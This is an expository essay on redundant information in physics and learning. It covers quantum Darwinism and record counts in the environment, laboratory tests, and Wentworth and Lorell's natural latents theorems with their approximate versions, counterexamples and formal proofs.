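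*What we know, and don’t, and why* gives a further argument for assuming an orderly past. It considers someone who remembers receiving a sweater at Christmas. If all past states compatible with the present were equally likely, her memory would probably be a chance fluctuation. So would every experimental record, which would leave no reason to believe the laws of physics that led to this conclusion. Assuming a low-entropy beginning removes the problem and makes it likely that she did get the sweater.

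It's less clear how the beginning of the universe makes a particular tape or pond ready billions of years later. Stradis (2021), in *Memory, the Fork Asymmetry, and the Initial State*, points out that the account Albert developed with Barry Loewer does not fully specify this, and tries to fill the gap. The swapping rule illustrates the gap, because a blank cell allows copies without producing any.

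### Redundancy as a fact of history

The amount of redundancy in a system therefore depends on its initial state as well as its laws of motion. The same register and rule can produce three copies of a word or only one, depending on how the register starts. The redundancy people observe depends on the history of their part of the universe, which began with a great deal of spare capacity and still has some left.

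Some redundancy doesn't depend on records. A sealed gas at equilibrium has the same temperature throughout, and every region of a cold magnet has the same direction of magnetisation. The magnet does need spare capacity, and enough heat destroys the shared direction, but the magnet doesn't need a record of how it was made. A world at complete equilibrium could therefore still have a few redundant quantities, such as temperature. It would not have pencils, forests of related trees, or fossils, which exist in many copies or leave many traces only because blank material was available.

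This limits the redundant information hypothesis less than it might seem to. A mind has to store what it learns, and a memory with no blank cells can't copy anything. Learners can therefore exist only where some low-entropy material is left, and other things can leave records there too. The hypothesis could still fail in such places, because the presence of blank cells doesn't determine which facts get copied into them or how many times.

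## How many copies does the environment keep?

Two people looking at the same chair absorb different photons, yet they agree about where the chair is. They agree because the light leaving the chair carries information about its position many times over, and each person needs only a tiny part of that light. The physicist Wojciech Zurek builds on this fact in *Quantum Darwinism* (2009), where he argues that an object's surroundings hold many records of a few of its properties and almost none of the others. Observers can then learn the recorded properties separately, without disturbing the object, and reach the same conclusions.

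Quantum Darwinism is a physics theory named for the idea that some states of an object survive contact with its surroundings and leave many "offspring" in the form of records.

### Copying one property at a time

In everyday physics, an object is in one place or another, even if nobody knows which. A quantum object can also be in a superposition of two places. This differs from ordinary ignorance, because experiments can detect interference between the two alternatives. Measuring the object's position finds it in one place and ends the superposition. An observer therefore usually can't learn an unknown quantum state without changing it, which makes it puzzling that several people can inspect the same chair and agree.

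The simplest quantum system is a qubit, which has two basic states, 0 and 1, and can be in any superposition of them. Suppose the copying rule for two cells acts on a qubit and a blank qubit. It leaves 00 alone and turns 10 into 11. Quantum laws are linear, so these two cases also determine what happens to every superposition. If the first qubit starts in the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the result is

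(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

Two copies of the superposition would instead be

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2.

If both qubits are measured, they always agree in the first state but disagree half the time in the second. The rule therefore copies whether the qubit is 0 or 1 without copying the superposition. This is the reasoning behind the no-cloning theorem, which rules out a universal copier but allows a machine to copy one chosen property any number of times. A different machine could copy whether the qubit is in the state |0⟩ + |1⟩ or |0⟩ − |1⟩, but it would not copy whether the qubit is 0 or 1.

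An ordinary object's interactions with its surroundings determine which of its properties the surroundings record. Most of these interactions depend on distance, so the surroundings mainly record position. Pointer states are the states that these interactions leave unchanged. Once the surroundings have recorded the pointer state, nobody can detect a superposition of pointer states by measuring the object alone, a loss called decoherence. A single good record is enough for decoherence, but agreement among many observers requires many records.

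The copied state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 still contains both alternatives, and the records agree within each. In *Quantum Theory of the Classical*, Zurek (2018) adopts Everett's idea that an observer perceives the rest of the world relative to her own records, but he does not think this commits him to believing that many worlds exist. Quantum Darwinism explains why observers who see an outcome agree about it, but it is more controversial whether it also explains why they see only one outcome.

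### Counting the records

To count records, physicists divide the surroundings into fragments that different observers could examine separately. Let H_S be the entropy of the object's pointer state, and let δ be the share of this information that an observer is willing to do without. If a typical fragment needs to contain a fraction f_δ of the surroundings to supply (1 − δ)H_S bits, the redundancy count is

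R_δ = 1/f_δ.

If an observer can learn nearly everything about the pointer state from a hundredth of the environment, a hundred observers can each do so from a separate fragment.

Suppose a system holds one random bit, and each of 100 bits in its surroundings is a copy with a 10% chance of error. One copy gives 0.53 bits of information about the system, two give 0.74, three give 0.86, four give 0.92 and five give 0.96. With δ = 5%, a fragment needs five copies, so the redundancy count is 20. With δ = 1%, a fragment needs eight, so the count is 12. The count depends only weakly on δ because each extra copy removes a large part of the remaining uncertainty.

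Physicists usually plot the information in a fragment against the fragment's size. If the surroundings hold many records, the curve climbs steeply and then levels off at H_S, because collecting more only confirms what the observer already knows. The earlier this plateau starts, the more records there are. A straight line would mean that every part of the surroundings carried something new.

In quantum systems, the curve can rise again at the far end. The quantum version of mutual information is

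I(S:F) = H_S + H_F − H_SF,

where S is the system, F is a fragment, and each H is a von Neumann entropy. This is the quantum counterpart of ordinary entropy, and it is zero for a completely specified quantum state. If a qubit starts in an equal superposition and 100 blank qubits copy it perfectly, all three entropies are one bit for any fragment smaller than the whole, so the mutual information is one bit. But the system and all 100 qubits together are in a completely specified state. For the whole of the surroundings, H_SF is therefore zero and the mutual information jumps to two bits.

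The second bit concerns the relation between the two halves of the superposition, such as whether the original state was |0⟩ + |1⟩ or |0⟩ − |1⟩. Learning it requires measuring the system and all 100 qubits. So a single missing photon can hide a superposition of a chair, which is why nobody notices one.

The table gives the bits of information about a one-bit system in fragments of different sizes, when the surroundings have 100 parts.

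| Contents of the surroundings | 1 part | 5 parts | 40 parts | 60 parts | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect quantum copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary copies with 10% errors | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Parity of all 100 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Typical random quantum state | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The last row is for a state picked at random from all possible joint states of the system and its 100 qubits. Forty of the qubits give only about a millionth of a bit of information about the system. As Zurek explains, an observer can learn almost nothing from a small fragment of the environment in such a state, but nearly everything once they have half of it. Two separate fragments can't both be larger than half, so two observers can't both learn the system's state.

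Almost all possible joint states are like this, so even in quantum mechanics a plateau requires blank material and an interaction that makes copies.

### A grain of dust in sunlight

Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated the redundancy count for a nearly everyday situation. In their model, a small sphere of insulating material is in a superposition of two positions, and light from a distant hot body such as the Sun reaches it from one direction. The sphere is heavy enough that the photons don't noticeably push it. How each photon scatters depends slightly on the sphere's position.

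A single photon in this model carries almost no information about which of the two positions the sphere is in, because its wavelength is much longer than the distance between them and it scatters almost identically from either. *Objectivity Through State Broadcasting* (2013) analyses the same kind of sphere and finds that a large group of photons together contains enough information to tell the positions apart almost perfectly.

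Riedel and Zurek found that, once the sphere has been in the light for much longer than the decoherence time τ_D, the redundancy count after a time t is about

R_δ = (t/τ_D) / ln[1/(2δ ln 2)].

Records accumulate at a steady rate. After 1,000 decoherence times, the environment holds about 510 records if each can be missing no more than 10% of the information, and about 230 if each can be missing no more than 1%. Decoherence times are extremely short even for tiny objects, so the count soon becomes very large.

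According to Riedel and Zurek, the photons scattered by a dust grain one micrometre across contain about 100 million records of its location after one microsecond of sunlight. *Amplification, Redundancy, and the Quantum Chernoff Information* (2013) repeats this figure and adds that the records give the location to within a micrometre.

The figure is probably much too high. The formula assumes that the light's wavelength is much longer than the grain, but most sunlight has a wavelength of roughly a micrometre or less. At 1,000 watts per square metre, only three or four thousand photons strike a grain of that size in a microsecond, and each record needs at least one scattered photon. In a footnote to their follow-up, *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination*, Riedel and Zurek (2011) say that the redundancy count equals the number of scattered photons when a single photon is enough to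 distinguish the positions. A few thousand records per microsecond is therefore more realistic. Even at that rate, a grain leaves billions of records in a second of sunlight, so their main conclusion still holds.

The count also assumes the best possible measurement on each set of photons. A person with normal eyesight standing a metre away can distinguish points only if they are at least about 0.3 mm apart, so she can't locate the grain to within a micrometre at a glance. In 2010, Riedel and Zurek left it to future research to determine where in space the records end up.

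### Surroundings without readable records

If the light comes equally from every direction, the same calculation gives no records, because an observer can't tell whether a photon bounced off the grain or was travelling that way from the start. Riedel and Zurek point out that someone relying on scattered light inside an evenly glowing oven would see nothing. Yet decoherence is fastest in the oven, because light hits the grain from all sides. The surroundings can therefore destroy a superposition efficiently without leaving a record that anyone could read from a part of them.

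Light is rarely completely even, and a slight unevenness is enough for records to build up. Riedel and Zurek define the receptivity of the surroundings, α, as the rate at which they gain records divided by the rate of decoherence. It is 1 for light from a single point and 0 for the completely even light in the oven. If α is 0.01, the number of records still grows without limit, but reaching any given number takes 100 times as long as when α is 1. Lamps and the Sun cover only part of an object's view, so they expect ordinary light to produce fewer records than light from a single point by only a small factor.

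Zwolak, Quan and Zurek (2009), in *Quantum Darwinism in non-ideal environments*, found a similar result for an environment of qubits that start out partly random. If each qubit starts with h bits of entropy, the redundancy count is roughly proportional to 1 − h when h is close to 1. Raising h from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore removes about nine tenths of the records. Low entropy is not enough by itself, because a qubit that starts in a definite state records nothing if the interaction doesn't change that state.

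Some interactions produce few copies even when the object's initial state is widely spread out. Zurek also describes a model in which a vibrating object interacts with many other oscillators. The redundancy count is about s^(2δ), where s measures the spread of the object's initial state. If s is a million, the count is only about 16 for δ = 10% and 1.3 for δ = 1%. In this model, an observer who wants nearly all the information needs most of the surroundings.

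Air molecules bounce off a chair just as photons do and carry away information about its position. But the molecules then hit one another. If a molecule with a record collides with one whose path nobody knows, the outcome depends on both, and an observer may need to measure both to recover the record. After many collisions, when the air is close to equilibrium, the information still exists, but it has become synergistic instead of redundant, and she would have to measure a large part of the air in the room to recover it.

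Photons, by contrast, hardly affect one another, so their records can last as long as they travel. Zurek (2021), in *Emergence of the Classical from within the Quantum Universe*, calls sight the clearest example of how people learn from their surroundings, and thinks hearing is similar because sound also travels in waves. So even air can carry readable records, if the records are in the collective motion of many molecules rather than the paths of single ones.

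### Laboratory tests

Early tests of quantum Darwinism used photons. According to *Revealing the emergence of classicality in nitrogen-vacancy centers* (Unden, Louzon and colleagues, 2018), the experimenters created the redundancy artificially by preparing a GHZ state, the kind of state that perfect quantum copying produces. Such an experiment can confirm that a state full of records has the expected plateau, but not that interactions outside the laboratory produce such states.

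Unden and colleagues therefore used an interaction that occurs naturally in diamond around a nitrogen-vacancy centre, a defect in which a nitrogen atom sits beside a missing carbon atom. The system was the spin of one electron in the defect, and the surroundings were nearby nuclei of carbon-13, an isotope that makes up 1.1% of natural carbon. These nuclei act as tiny magnets, and each rotates differently depending on the electron's state. The team aligned the four nuclei that interacted most strongly with the electron, put the electron in a superposition, and let the electron and nuclei evolve undisturbed.

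After 14.5 microseconds, each of the four nuclei had a nearly complete record by the team's standard. That standard was generous, since it allowed a record of one bit to be missing up to 1/e of a bit, or about 0.37 bits. An ordinary copy that was wrong 7% of the time would meet it. The result also depended on corrections for errors in preparing and reading the nuclei. Without the correction for preparation, the redundancy was weaker. By about 20 microseconds, three of the nuclei had rotated almost a full turn, and some of the information had flowed back to the electron. The team expects such reversals to average out when many nuclei interact with the electron at different strengths.

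*Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* (Zhu, Salice and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a larger artificial environment. Two entangled qubits were the system, and ten others were the environment, interacting with the system but not with each other. The researchers chose the details of each interaction at random, so that most of the copies were imperfect. They then measured the system's state for each possible result of measuring the environment. With two qubits in the environment, these states were widely scattered, but with six and then ten they clustered more and more tightly around the two pointer states.

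The information plateau for this 12-qubit arrangement comes from numerical calculations, averaged over ten random choices of the interactions. A smaller experiment, with nine qubits, measured mutual information directly. One qubit was the system, four were its surroundings, and the other four disturbed the surroundings to test how robust the records were.

These experiments show that suitable interactions can produce records as quantum theory predicts, but they are too small to show much about redundancy on an everyday scale. With four nuclei, the redundancy count cannot exceed four, and the smallest possible fragment is a quarter of the surroundings. The experimenters also prepared the surroundings in an orderly state and used parts that hardly affected one another. The experiments can't show whether most objects have surroundings like that, and the case of air suggests that many don't.

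### When can an observer read a record?

The height of a plateau can be misleading, because quantum mutual information includes correlations that nobody can read from a fragment alone. Physicists often split it into two parts:

I(S:F) = χ + D.

The Holevo quantity χ is an upper limit on the classical information about the system that an observer can get by measuring the fragment. The quantum discord D is the rest of the quantum mutual information between the system and the fragment.

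Two qubits can be in a noisy entangled state with exactly one bit of quantum mutual information, although measuring one gives at most 0.45 bits about the other. If one qubit is the system and the other is a fragment of its environment, the fragment would be at the height of the plateau on a graph of mutual information for a one-bit system, but it would be a worse record than an ordinary copy with a 10% chance of error.

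Korbicz (2021), in *Roads to objectivity*, questions whether quantum mutual information is the right measure. He notes that almost all quantum states have some discord, and that reading a fragment then generally disturbs the joint state of the fragment and the system. This is a problem for a theory in which observers are supposed to find things out without disturbing them. He accepts that the plateau condition puts some limit on discord. One reason is that a qubit cannot be as strongly entangled with each of two separate fragments as it is with the single fragment in the example. A long plateau is therefore better evidence of classical records than a single high value of mutual information.

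Stricter definitions avoid the problem. One, spectrum broadcast structure, requires that the state of each fragment reveal the pointer state without error, and that the fragments be independent once the pointer state is known. These requirements are close to the quantum versions of redundancy and mediation, the two conditions for a natural latent. Another, strong quantum Darwinism, drops the independence requirement but still requires that all the information a fragment shares with the system be classical.

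Exact spectrum broadcast structure has the same weakness as exact redundancy, because real records contain errors. In *Functional Information in Quantum Darwinism*, Tank (2026) argues that the exact structure is often too strict to check except in small systems, and proposes counting a fragment only if its Holevo quantity is at least (1 − δ)H_S. The redundancy count is then the size of the surroundings divided by the smallest fragment size at which at least half of randomly chosen fragments pass this test.

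This is a sensible way to leave out unreadable correlations, but it isn't entirely new, because Unden and colleagues had already based their redundancy count on the Holevo quantity. Tank criticises other methods for their arbitrary thresholds, but he still has to choose δ. The Holevo quantity is also only an upper limit on the information a measurement can extract, so a fragment could pass the test even if reading it required a measurement that no eye or camera can make.

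Another approach is to test whether an observer could rebuild the system's state from a fragment of the environment. *Quantum Darwinism and the quality of Petz recovery* (Torvinen, Keski-Vakkuri and Pranzini, 2026) does this with Petz recovery, a standard mathematical procedure for undoing a noisy process. The quality of the reconstruction levels off as the fragment grows, much as mutual information does. But good recovery was possible without the system becoming classical or objective, so a plateau in recovery does not show that a fragment holds one of many classical records.

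### Riedel's comparison

Jess Riedel, a former student of Zurek's and his co-author on the sunlight calculation, has noted that this research resembles the redundant information hypothesis. Riedel works on a mathematical definition of the branches of a quantum state, such as the two alternatives in a copied superposition. He looks for variables that are recorded in many separate regions of space. Both research programmes use redundancy to pick out a few variables from a vast number of possible ones, and connect redundancy with agreement between observers.

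Chan, Lang and Jenner object that redundancy depends on how one divides a system into variables. Riedel says the same problem arises in defining branches, and that he and several others deal with it by taking regions of space as the parts. Changing the description inside one region should then not change the branches, but this approach rules out descriptions that mix distant regions. This supports Wentworth's answer that physics favours local parts.

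However, Zurek assumes that the world contains distinct systems, such as a chair or a measuring device, and says that how to define them is still an open question. Under that assumption, quantum Darwinism can be used to study which of a chair's properties the light records, but a theory of natural abstractions can't take the chair as given because the chair is one of the things it is supposed to explain.

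Riedel also suggests that redundancy may not be the most useful feature of high-level physical variables. Most variables that describe a fluid cannot be predicted on their own because their future depends on too many others, but physicists can forecast a few, such as density and temperature, reasonably well from their present values alone. A variable can have many copies without being predictable in this way. For example, thousands of newspapers may print a lottery result, but it doesn't help anyone predict the next one. Riedel has concentrated on variables that behave classically, whether or not they would interest any kind of mind.

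An object can also have a high redundancy count when only a tiny share of its information is copied redundantly. Locating a dust grain to within a micrometre in a room ten metres long, wide and high takes about 70 bits. If the grain is silicon and one micrometre across, its entropy is about 85 billion bits. Sunlight can record the 70 bits billions of times and leave almost no trace of the rest.

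## Does redundancy force different minds to share concepts?

Two people who catch different photons from the same dust grain can both work out where it is, but they may explain the light differently. One might think of a grain at a certain place, while the other uses a strange set of variables that predicts the same photons. Equally good predictors can have quite different internal structures, which is Quine's problem again. The most direct attempt to limit this problem is a theorem by Wentworth and Lorell about natural latents, the latent variables that satisfy both redundancy and mediation.

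Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. They give the same probability to every combination of values:

P_A(X₁,X₂) = P_B(X₁,X₂).

Alice explains the observations X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable Λ_A and Bob with Λ_B, and they may disagree about anything else. Each latent must satisfy mediation, which means it accounts for all the dependence between the observations, so that P(X₁,X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ), or equivalently I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.

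Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent he chose. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can in principle compute the value of Alice's.

### A mediator determines whatever is redundant

If a latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and each observation exactly determines another latent Λ′, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), then Λ determines Λ′.

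For discrete variables, the proof is short. Fix a value λ of the mediator, and let p be the probability, given λ, that f₁(X₁) has some value v. Since f₂(X₂) always equals f₁(X₁), the probability that both equal v is also p. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given λ, so this probability must equal p × p. Therefore p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. Once λ is known, each value of Λ′ is either certain or impossible, so Λ′ has only one possible value.

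For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of 20 random bits whose first ten bits are always the same, while the rest are independent. Whether the third and eighth bits are equal is redundant information, because either string reveals it. A latent that makes the two strings independent has to contain all ten shared bits, so it also determines whether the third and eighth are equal.

A natural latent is redundant, so every other mediator determines it, making it the smallest mediator. It is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant variable, making it the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observations, their latents therefore determine each other, which means they contain the same information and differ only in how they label it.

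So if Alice's latent is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he chooses. The converse also holds. Bob could choose X₁ as his latent, because X₁ provides no further information about X₂ once it is known. He could also choose X₂. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant. She already assumed that it mediates, so it is a natural latent.

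The converse relies on choices few real minds would make, such as predicting one half of a photograph by memorising every pixel of the other half. If Bob's memory is too small to hold X₁ or X₂, Alice might be able to translate a latent that isn't natural. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim that natural latents are the only ones guaranteed to be translatable "absent further constraints".

### Carol's coin

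The theorem also holds approximately. For two observations,

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ. The right side adds up the dependence that Λ does not explain and the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given each observation.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol's two batches of 1,000 tosses. Λ is the coin's bias, and the batches are exactly independent given Λ. Λ′ is the side that came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines Λ′, and the second leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. They check this figure with a rough estimate. A thousand tosses determine the bias to within about 0.03, so Λ′ is in serious doubt only for coins whose bias is within 0.03 of one half. These are about 6% of all coins, and each contributes at most one bit of uncertainty, so the average is at most about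 0.06 bits.

Their general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, so it allows at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority once the bias is known. Counting the two errors separately, as above, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, which they leave as an exercise. The actual value is about 0.041 bits, so even the looser bound is reasonably good.

The majority is not itself a natural latent, however, because the first batch's majority accounts for only about one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. If Carol instead recorded which of eight equal ranges the proportion of heads fell into, this finer variable would be a better mediator, reducing the unexplained information from 2.9 bits to about 1.2. It would also be less redundant, because the second batch would leave about 0.35 bits of uncertainty about what she had recorded.

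*$500 Bounty Problem* gives a similar example, in which someone tosses a coin in two batches of 200. It proposes the first binary digit of the bias as a natural latent because either batch reveals whether the bias is above or below one half. This argument establishes only redundancy. If all biases are equally likely, the digit leaves unexplained about 1.8 of the 2.7 bits of information that the two batches share.

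### When is there a natural latent to find?

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists if and only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. The constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), comes from the redundancy condition, and the independence comes from the mediation condition. The two 20-bit strings meet both conditions, and their ten shared bits are the natural latent.

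Natural latents can also arise over time. Suppose someone shakes a closed cup of dice for a minute. The faces showing before and after are unrelated, but the number of dice stays the same, and anyone who sees the dice at either moment can count them. The number is therefore a natural latent between the two moments. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent whenever part of a system's state stays fixed over some period while the rest mixes thoroughly.

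Exact cases like these are fragile. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* explains that an exact natural latent requires the Gács–Körner and Wyner measures of common information to be equal, and they differ for almost every distribution. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* describes two people watching a room through cameras in opposite corners. The contents of the room are the obvious candidate for a natural latent, but one percent noise in the feeds is enough to rule out an exact one.

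Approximate solutions can still exist when there is noise. If two fair bits agree 99% of the time, a copy of X₁ can serve as the latent. Conditioning on it makes the two bits exactly independent, and knowing X₂ leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. If the bits agree only 89% of the time, the same copy has an error of half a bit. A constant latent has the same error because it leaves all the shared information unexplained, so neither of these simple options is a good summary.

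### Containing information without having the concept

Redundancy without mediation would give Alice only part of what she wants. Bob's model does contain the information in any redundant variable, because every such variable is a function of his mediator. But the ten bits shared by the two strings have 2¹⁰²⁴ different yes-or-no functions, all of them redundant, and Bob can't have a separate concept for more than a tiny fraction of them.

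If the latent must also mediate between X₁ and X₂, the only candidate is all ten bits together. Even then, Alice's guarantee doesn't require Bob to represent those bits separately. He could use the whole of X₁ as his latent, which also contains ten bits unrelated to X₂. Bob's latent must also be natural to be equivalent to Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect that minds will often use natural latents. A mind with limited memory benefits from the smallest summary that still predicts everything, and a mind whose inputs may fail benefits from tracking information that is available in several places. Natural latents fit both descriptions. This plausibly explains why minds might converge, but Wentworth and Lorell offer it as an intuition, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

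Because the theorem allows any relabelling, it guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone could find it or carry it out. For example, Alice might store the shared bits as they are while Bob encrypts them with a fixed key. Each version determines the other, so mathematically they are the same latent. A translator could list all 1,024 pairs of values if there were ten bits, but with a thousand bits she would have to break the cipher.

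The assumption that Bob's latent mediates constrains his mind less than it seems to. If Bob has no latent and predicts X₂ directly from X₁, one can still treat X₁ as his mediator. The theorem then shows only that Alice's latent is a function of X₁, which reveals little about Bob's mind. When mediation is only partial, the guarantee weakens by a corresponding amount. If Bob tracks nine of the ten shared bits, his latent leaves one bit of dependence unexplained, and he may know nothing about the tenth bit of Alice's latent.

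Alice and Bob also have to divide what they observe into the same X₁ and X₂, which is a substantial assumption in itself.

### When predictions nearly agree

The theorem requires identical predictions, which rules out some ordinary differences in knowledge. If Alice has learned the bias of a die, its rolls are independent for her, and her natural latent over them is a constant. Bob, who hasn't learned the bias, still needs it to explain why the rolls resemble one another. Alice and Bob may have the same concept of bias, but the theorem doesn't apply to them because their predictions differ.

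Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a scientist who works with natural latents can be confident that her concepts will carry over into later theories. They mention general relativity, which reduces to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit. But the two theories make slightly different predictions even about the planets, so any guarantee that concepts carry over has to allow for theories whose predictions agree only approximately.

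*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that there is no simple guarantee that redundancy makes different minds share concepts. In its example, a channel receives a million random bits and outputs another million. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or less than one in a quadrillion. The million-bit message is a natural latent for Alice, but a constant is a natural latent for Bob, because he expects almost no correlation between input and output. Both latents have errors of only about 10⁻⁹ bits.

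The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small for a system of this size, yet their latents differ by a million bits. With longer channels and smaller probabilities, both latents become more accurate, but the gap between them grows exponentially relative to the divergence. So no general bound can limit the difference between natural latents in proportion to the divergence.

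One commenter replied that Alice and Bob should have different latents because they live in very different worlds. This seems right. Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is enough to move someone from near certainty in one view to near certainty in the other, and a single test message could do that. Another commenter thought realistic agents would keep both hypotheses and assign a probability to each.

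That approach largely solves the problem in this example. Let Λ record whether the channel works and, if it does, what the message is. Given Λ, the input and output are exactly independent. Since both agents are nearly certain whether the channel works, seeing either the input or the output leaves each of them with less than 10⁻¹³ bits of uncertainty about Λ. Λ is therefore an excellent natural latent for both, and they disagree only about which of its values are likely.

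The essay's own repair, which is broadly similar, constructs each agent's latent by resampling. In the channel example, the two resampled latents still differ in content by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. A later addition extends this to a general bound, but the bound grows with the number of parts, so it is weak for large systems. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* gives a related theorem: if a latent remains natural when the weights of a mixture change, it is also natural over each distribution in the mixture.

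### Latents with private noise

Strict redundancy excludes the exact bias of Carol's coin, so Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser definition. A stochastic natural latent is one for which three quantities are small:

I(Λ;X₂|X₁), I(Λ;X₁|X₂) and I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

Someone who has seen X₁ may still be unsure about Λ, but also seeing X₂ wouldn't help much. A deterministic natural latent must meet the stricter conditions that H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are small.

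A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrated the difference between the two kinds of latent with a cold room where the mirror may be foggy and a person may have goose pimples, depending on the temperature. Once the person knows whether the mirror is foggy, her skin gives her no further information about the temperature, but she still doesn't know the exact temperature. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, and whether it is above or below the point where the mirror fogs is a deterministic one. Another reader pointed out that this works only if fog and goose pimples appear at about the same temperature.

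The looser, stochastic definition gives a weaker guarantee. If Alice adds the result of a private coin toss to a natural latent, the new variable is still a stochastic natural latent, but nothing in Bob's model determines the result. The March 2025 version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper used stochastic latents and guaranteed only that Bob's latent would faithfully express what Alice's does. In August 2025, they thought they had proved that wherever a good stochastic latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one exists too. They rewrote the paper around deterministic latents, believing this lost no generality.

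The proof depended on the flawed claim that resampling preserves redundancy. In one counterexample, the error grew more than tenfold. Later counterexamples, in the discussion of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, showed that it can grow by an arbitrarily large factor, so no choice of constant makes the original claim true. The translation theorem was unaffected because its proof starts from a deterministic latent, but Wentworth and Lorell no longer had a proof that such latents exist wherever stochastic ones do.

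They recovered a smaller result within days. If one redraws Λ using X₁ alone, and then again using X₂ alone, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution to the final one is at most the sum of the original Λ's two redundancy errors. This limits how far the distribution as a whole can move, whereas the failed claim had been that the redrawn variable would satisfy the redundancy conditions nearly as well as before.

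### How much does removing the noise cost?

Gillen and Harwood, who found the mistake, still thought the main conjecture was true. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they compared the best stochastic and deterministic latents for pairs of two-valued variables. The total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. Searches over pairs of three-valued variables gave ratios of about 1.79.

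They also showed that some deterministic latent always has an error no larger than the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). A constant achieves the first bound, and a copy of X₁ or X₂ achieves the others. The smallest of the three can be much larger than the lowest achievable error, as a commenter pointed out using partly matching strings. For the two 20-bit strings, all three quantities are ten bits, but the ten shared bits are a natural latent with zero error.

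Lorell announced a new proof of the conjecture in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (August 2026). He had spent about a month using language models to write it in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A commenter who had independently formalised the conjecture connected Lorell's proof to his own version and checked that too. The checks made an error unlikely, but nobody had produced an explanation that people could follow.

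The proof shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most C times that of any stochastic latent, with C = 1,771. The failed proof would have given C = 9. Contributors soon reduced C to 698 and then to 96, and one reported that it cannot be lower than 1.948. If so, the earlier numerical searches missed some harder cases. The same contributor also reported a checked proof for more than two observations, with a constant that depends on the number of observations.

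In the example of Carol's coin, a constant of this size makes the bound too large to be useful. The bias is an exact mediator, but each redundancy error is about half a bit, because doubling the number of tosses always adds about half a bit of information about the bias. Larger batches don't reduce this error, though it becomes a smaller share of the information the batches share. The redundancy errors total about one bit, so with C = 96 the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 96 bits, while a constant latent already has an error of only 3.9 bits. For now the theorem is informative only when the stochastic errors are below about 1% of the shared information.

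Harwood and Gillen's searches suggest that the true error is far lower, but a stronger version of the result turned out to be false. The contributor who announced the reduction to 698 wanted to show that the deterministic latent could mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, with only the redundancy error growing, by a bounded factor. Another commenter posted a counterexample found by Claude, an AI model. It uses two fair bits that agree 99% of the time, and a latent that reveals X₁ with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. This latent explains 1% of the shared information, with a redundancy error of about 0.0008 bits. A constant latent explains none of it, and any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.08 bits, a hundred times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the chance of revealing X₁ shrinks. The contributor accepted the counterexample and turned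 to a weaker version.

### Condensation

A natural latent combines everything that X₁ and X₂ share into a single variable. If both cameras show an elephant and a lamp, the theorem gives no reason to treat the elephant and the lamp as separate things. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which *Condensation* compares with Wentworth's research, breaks shared information into smaller pieces by allowing a separate latent for every group of observations.

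Suppose three photographs show two spaniels and a poodle. One bit, a, represents what all three dogs have in common, and another, b, represents what only the spaniels share. Each photograph also has a random bit of its own:

X₁ = (a, b, u₁), X₂ = (a, b, u₂), X₃ = (a, u₃).

No exact natural latent exists over all three photographs, because only a is redundant across them, and the spaniel photographs still share b once a is known. A condensation assigns a to all three photographs, b to the first two, and each remaining bit to its own photograph. *Condensation and relevance* compares this assignment to a card catalogue that directs a reader to the books she needs.

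Eisenstat scores a model on each set of observations by adding up the entropy of all the latents that contribute to the set. Each latent counts only for the entropy it adds to the latents above it, which are those that contribute to larger groups. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the observations, and a perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every set. The poodle photograph has two bits of entropy, and its latents, a and u₃, also have two in total. If a modeller put all five bits into one variable that generates every photograph, the score for the poodle photograph would be five.

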